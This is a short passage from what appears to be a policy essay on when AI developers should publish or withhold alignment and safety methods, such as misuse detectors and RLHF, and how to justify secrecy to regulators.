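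Sharing by default seems sensible for methods that mainly detect dangerous behaviour, contain agents or test safeguards. For methods like RLHF, a company could first share the technique with other developers and evaluators, then publish it unless they found a serious danger. It should usually withhold details that would help people evade a safeguard, such as the exact examples a misuse detector misses. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about who gains from publication apply here too, and a careless developer may be the one who most needs the method.

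A company that keeps an alignment method secret for safety reasons could explain to a regulator or an embedded evaluator what harm it expects publication to cause. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy is for public safety or commercial advantage.
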